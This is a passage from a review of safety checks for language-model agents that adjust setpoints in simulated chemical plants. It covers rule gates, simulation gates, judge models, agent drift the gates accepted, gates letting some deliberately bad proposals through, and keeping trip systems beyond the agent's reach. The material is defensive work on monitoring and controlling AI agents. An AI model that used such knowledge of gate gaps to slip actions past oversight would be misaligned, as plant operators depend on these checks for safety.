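4. If no proposal achieves this, it ranks them. Avoiding a trip beats having one, and a later trip beats an earlier one. The plant receives the best proposal only if it beats doing nothing.

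When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, its first proposal passed only 3 percent of the time, so the results depended heavily on the retries and the ranking.

The remaining two checks use ADMIT, a set of rules that *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a series of gates. The agent has to submit a structured record with each action, and ordinary software examines the record.

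| Gate | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and its references exist |
| T1 | The cited evidence appears in a trusted log of plant data; the model's own diagnosis doesn't count |
| T2 | The record identifies the relevant hazard |
| T3 | The agent has authority for this action in the current operating mode and has followed the procedure |
| T4 | A 30-minute simulation shows an acceptable result |

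ADMIT rejects any action that fails even one gate, however good the rest of the record is. It also gives accepted actions a weighted score. The gates are necessary because without the gates, an action with no marks for authority and procedure but full marks for everything else would score 0.80 out of 1.

One set of OperAItor runs used T0 to T3, which need no simulation, and another added T4. That gate measures how close each variable comes to its protective limit. For a reading *s* with normal value *s*₀ and upper limit *L*, the safety margin is

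*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀).

For a lower limit, it is

*m* = (*s* − *L*) / (*s*₀ − *L*).

The margin is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The plant's margin at any moment is the smallest *m* among its variables. T4 rejects an action if the simulation crosses a protective limit, or if

lowest margin with the action < lowest margin with no action − 0.2.

For the column pressure, *s*₀ is 1.0 bar and *L* is 1.35 bar. Suppose that without any action the pressure would peak at 1.175 bar, a margin of 0.5, and that no other variable would come closer to its limit. T4 would accept an action that raised the peak to 1.245 bar, where the margin is 0.3, but no higher.

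T4 also rejects an action that only delays a trip, even if doing nothing would cause one sooner. The digital twin can use such an action, and the extra minutes might give someone time to repair the fault. The allowance of 0.2 can also erode slowly because it applies anew at each decision.

### How often the plant stopped

With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with one.

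| Model | Unchecked | Judge | Digital twin | Rules (T0–T3) | Rules and simulation (T0–T4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Checking helped most where the agent had many chances to interfere or the model was weak. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and GPT-5 nano kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. The plant survived the fault, but these adjustments had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum ran low afterwards. An action chosen with the digital twin prevented the low drum level, but the judge did not.

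Each combination ran only once per scenario, so luck may explain some of the differences. If a check had no effect, any scenario whose outcome changed would be equally likely to get better or worse. The rules cut GPT-5 nano's stops from 9 to 5. Even if they prevented four stops and caused none, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. Llama's drop from 13 to 7 is stronger evidence, since the corresponding probability could be as low as one in 32. The two extra stops with the judge could easily be chance, and when GPT-5 nano decided on events, there was one fewer stop with the judge. The table gives little reason to rely on a judge, but it doesn't show that judges do harm.

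When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama agent did nothing, while the agent that had to complete an ADMIT record started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the record and the feedback on rejected proposals guided the model towards a usable command. Llama's improvement may therefore not have come from blocking bad actions, and a good form might achieve much of it without any gates. The ADMIT runs also used a language model for planning, which other runs may not have done.

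The comparison with no agent makes all the agents look better than they should, because starting a spare pump can help in eight of the scenarios, and a plant could do that with a simple automatic rule. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises against using a language model where a rule base already covers the problem. A fairer test would compare the agents with such a rule or with trained operators.

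Four scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The right response in these scenarios may be a controlled shutdown, which counts as a failure in the stop count. Five stops may therefore be close to the best possible result, although combinations of actions might do better.

Vyas and Mercangöz also helped develop ADMIT, so this isn't an independent test of it. In a separate trial, they fed the gates deliberately unacceptable proposals, and the gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. They don't explain why the other eight weren't blocked.

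### A paused clock and a perfect twin

The simulated plant was paused while the agent and the checks ran. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, each took on average 21 seconds without a check, 42 with the rules and 167 with the digital twin. Mistral with the twin took 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. This plant trips about seven minutes after a reflux pump fails, and the monitor can need two minutes to confirm the fault, so on a running plant Mistral's answer would have arrived after the trip.

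A language model's answer is based on the state of the plant when the model started work, even if the answer arrives in time. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats this as a delayed observation, with the model's settings held until its next answer. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a model controlled two small laboratory heaters. Its decisions took an average of 12 seconds on a simulated copy and 34 seconds on the real heaters, because the real temperatures kept changing while the model revised its answer, and the new readings conflicted with its predictions.

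The digital twin in OperAItor was also an exact copy of the plant, with complete information about its state and faults. A real twin has errors. For example, a twin built on the o3 study's reactor model would show no loss of benzene if an agent cooled the heater to 830 K, because that model fixes the conversion.

All four language models were small, and much stronger ones existed by the time the study appeared. Stronger models would probably choose better actions, though better information did not always help the small ones. In a side experiment on six difficult scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received extra material about the control loops and the process, but in several trials both still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

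The trip points were invented for the benchmark, without a HAZOP. The reaction runs in liquid at about 336 K, although industrial plants normally run it in gas at much higher temperatures. The counts can therefore help compare checks, but they don't predict how often a real plant would stop. The paper's savings of up to $265,000 add little information beyond the counts, because about 90 percent of the loss without agents is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

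### Drift, and targets that sit on a limit

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate copied the column's state, simulated 30 minutes under each proposal and tested the result against nine limits. If the proposal failed, the gate substituted the last target it had accepted. Rosenthal ran each case ten times, which makes it easier to judge whether the results were due to chance.

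At one operating point, the unchecked agent went badly wrong in six of ten runs. As the column drifted from its specification, the agent adopted the drifted values as its new targets, which allowed more drift. The gate reduced a near-worst-case measure of error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it accepted the early target changes because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. In one run it blocked the agent's attempt to return to the specification because the simulation showed that the column couldn't follow the change. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs.

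A gate can catch this kind of drift earlier if it also compares each proposal with the setpoint the engineer originally approved. For the imaginary heater, a limit of 2 K per change would still allow a move from 896 to 910 K in seven steps. A second limit of, say, 5 K from the approved setpoint would stop the agent after two steps.

Of the gate's 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the target purity and its upper limit were both 99 percent, so tiny overshoots by the ordinary controllers counted as violations. These blocks were unrelated to drift. At one otherwise well-behaved operating point, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs and ended them because there was no earlier target to fall back on. An optimizer's answer that lies on an active bound would cause the same problem in operation, so the setpoint based on it has to leave room for normal variation.

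Rosenthal also compared the unchecked agent with model predictive control, a standard method that uses a mathematical model to plan control actions. The agent was nearly three times better at bringing the column to its targets from unusual starting conditions, but about ten times worse at holding it steady against disturbances. This is a good reason to leave routine control to conventional software.

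### Restricting what an agent can request

Other designs narrow the agent's choices before anyone predicts the results. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a state machine, which lists the states a plant may be in and the permitted moves between them. For the hydrodealkylation plant, the states might include cold, circulating gas, heating and feeding toluene. If there were no permitted move directly from cold to feeding toluene, the agent could not start the toluene feed before recycled gas was available.

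In one study, language models had to find a route from a fault state to normal operation in randomly generated state machines. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five corrections, while a small Llama model did so in only 30 percent of the largest machines. A standard search algorithm also solves this problem, so any advantage of a language model would have to come from interpreting the fault. The states were also abstract, and in a real plant a permitted move between states could still fail if a valve stuck.

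*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) gives each control loop its own agent and settles conflicts with fixed priorities. Control engineers have long used selectors to settle conflicts this way. On a heater, one controller might request fuel to hold the gas temperature while another requests less to protect the tubes. A minimum selector passes on the smaller request regardless of the reasons given for the larger one, but this protects the tubes only if the limit set for them is correct.

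Their agents ran Qwen 2.5 7B on a single consumer graphics card and controlled the ventilation of a dairy barn over a four-day scenario. The agents wrote a reason for each decision in the logbook, which makes the decisions easier to audit. But o3's overview of the heater also gave reasons, and several were wrong, so an auditor should compare the log with sensor readings. Nogueira and Skogestad tested both fixed rules and a language model in the coordinating role. The guarantee that conflicts always have the same outcome depends on using the fixed rules.

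In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) uses fixed software to check proposals against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. The software confirms that the device exists, that the control system can move it and that the action is consistent with the position the device takes on failure. It also traces the effects downstream and applies a list of forbidden actions. In 50 model runs, the share with unsafe proposals ranged from 10 to 70 percent depending on the scenario, and the software caught every invalid proposal of the kinds it covered. It also missed no invalid proposals in a set of 43 proposals written to test it.

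Checks against diagrams catch only the kinds of error they cover. A proposal to lower the level setpoint of a leaking drum involves a real controller and a permitted value, so it would probably pass unless a rule specifically forbade it. These checks are good at catching invented valves and reversed actions, and they take little time. A plant could run them first and save the slower simulation for proposals that pass.

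### Keeping trips outside the agent's authority

Every check described so far can let a bad action through, so the plant needs protection that does not depend on them. In OperAItor, the agent's request replaces or adjusts the controller's request, and any active protective function then overrides both. The agent cannot change a trip point or bypass a trip. This separation is consistent with IEC 61511.

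A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this separation is worth. Suppose an agent's mistakes make a trip necessary once a year, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. An accident then happens about once in a hundred years. Now suppose the agent can also move the trip point, and wrongly does so in one of every ten such mistakes. The yearly accident rate becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

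or about one accident every nine years. The mistake that makes the agent push the heater too far, such as a belief that the tubes can take 975 K, is also likely to make it think the trip point is too low.

The agent should have no means of writing to the safety system, including its sensor calibrations and bypass switches. Forbidding such writes in the prompt is not enough. The agent can still receive trip readings through a one-way connection, which helps it avoid causing trips.

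A separate trip can still fail. OperAItor's protective functions read the plant's true state, which is impossible in a real plant. At Martinez, the flow meter gave the safety system a misleading reading. The valve that a trip commands may also be stuck. Even an agent that never touches the trips can make accidents more likely by needing the trips more often. At five trips a year instead of one, the accident rate in the example rises to one in twenty years.

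### Commissioning an agent in stages

In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that AI agents were controlling part of the Fadhili gas plant. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that the agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. They learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) and are not language models.

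Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's control system, so that the existing safety functions still applied. The companies introduced the agents section by section in three phases, and a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

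The plant has since used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 percent less power, according to Cook (2025). These substantial savings don't measure safety, which a plant would assess by comparing trips, alarms and operator takeovers before and after. The results are also weak evidence about language models, because Yokogawa trained these agents for one task on a model of one plant. The order of the steps is still sensible to copy.

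The table adapts it to a language-model agent on the imaginary hydrodealkylation heater. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Act on a simulator whose clock keeps running | Repeated runs of every fault in the HAZOP, in which the agent never brings a trip forward |
| Advice only | Recommend setpoints to an operator | At least 300 reviewed recommendations with none that would have caused harm |
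| Limited authority | Move the setpoint between 898 and 904 K, by at most 1 K every ten minutes | Six months with no increase in alarms or trips |
| Wider authority | Use more of the approved range | Continued monitoring, and a new approval for each extension |

The simulation should also include sensor drift and errors in the twin, such as a heat of reaction that is off by 20 percent. During the advice stage, data should flow only from the plant to the agent. *From Detection to Action* (2026) calls a model with this one-way link a digital shadow, and reserves "digital twin" for one with automatic links in both directions. Faults are rare, so most of the 300 recommendations will concern normal operation, but operators can add practice faults on a training simulator.

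ADMIT has similar levels of authority: advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous. Misra and colleagues allow authority to be reduced during an episode, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but never increased on the basis of a model's arguments for more. They also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions, so an agent can act properly without changing anything. They state that passing their tests is not permission to deploy.

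Once the agent has authority, engineers should track how often each check rejects its proposals, how long decisions take, how close the plant comes to its trip points and how well the twin predicts the plant's behavior. A growing gap between prediction and measurement is a reason to reduce the agent's authority even if nothing has gone wrong, because the catalyst may have aged or somebody may have changed the feed.

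The plant also needs written conditions for automatically removing the agent's authority. These might include a late decision, a failed sensor, any trip, a digital twin that is wrong by more than 10 K, or a new version of the language model. In *From Detection to Action*, a separate safety system carries out a fail-safe strategy if the agents find no valid action in time. In less urgent cases, control can return to a setpoint that engineers have approved for the current conditions. The agent's last setpoint is a poor fallback, as Rosenthal's drifting column showed.

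Operators also need practice at taking over from the agent. Switching it off for one planned shift a month would give them that practice and show whether the plant can still run without it.
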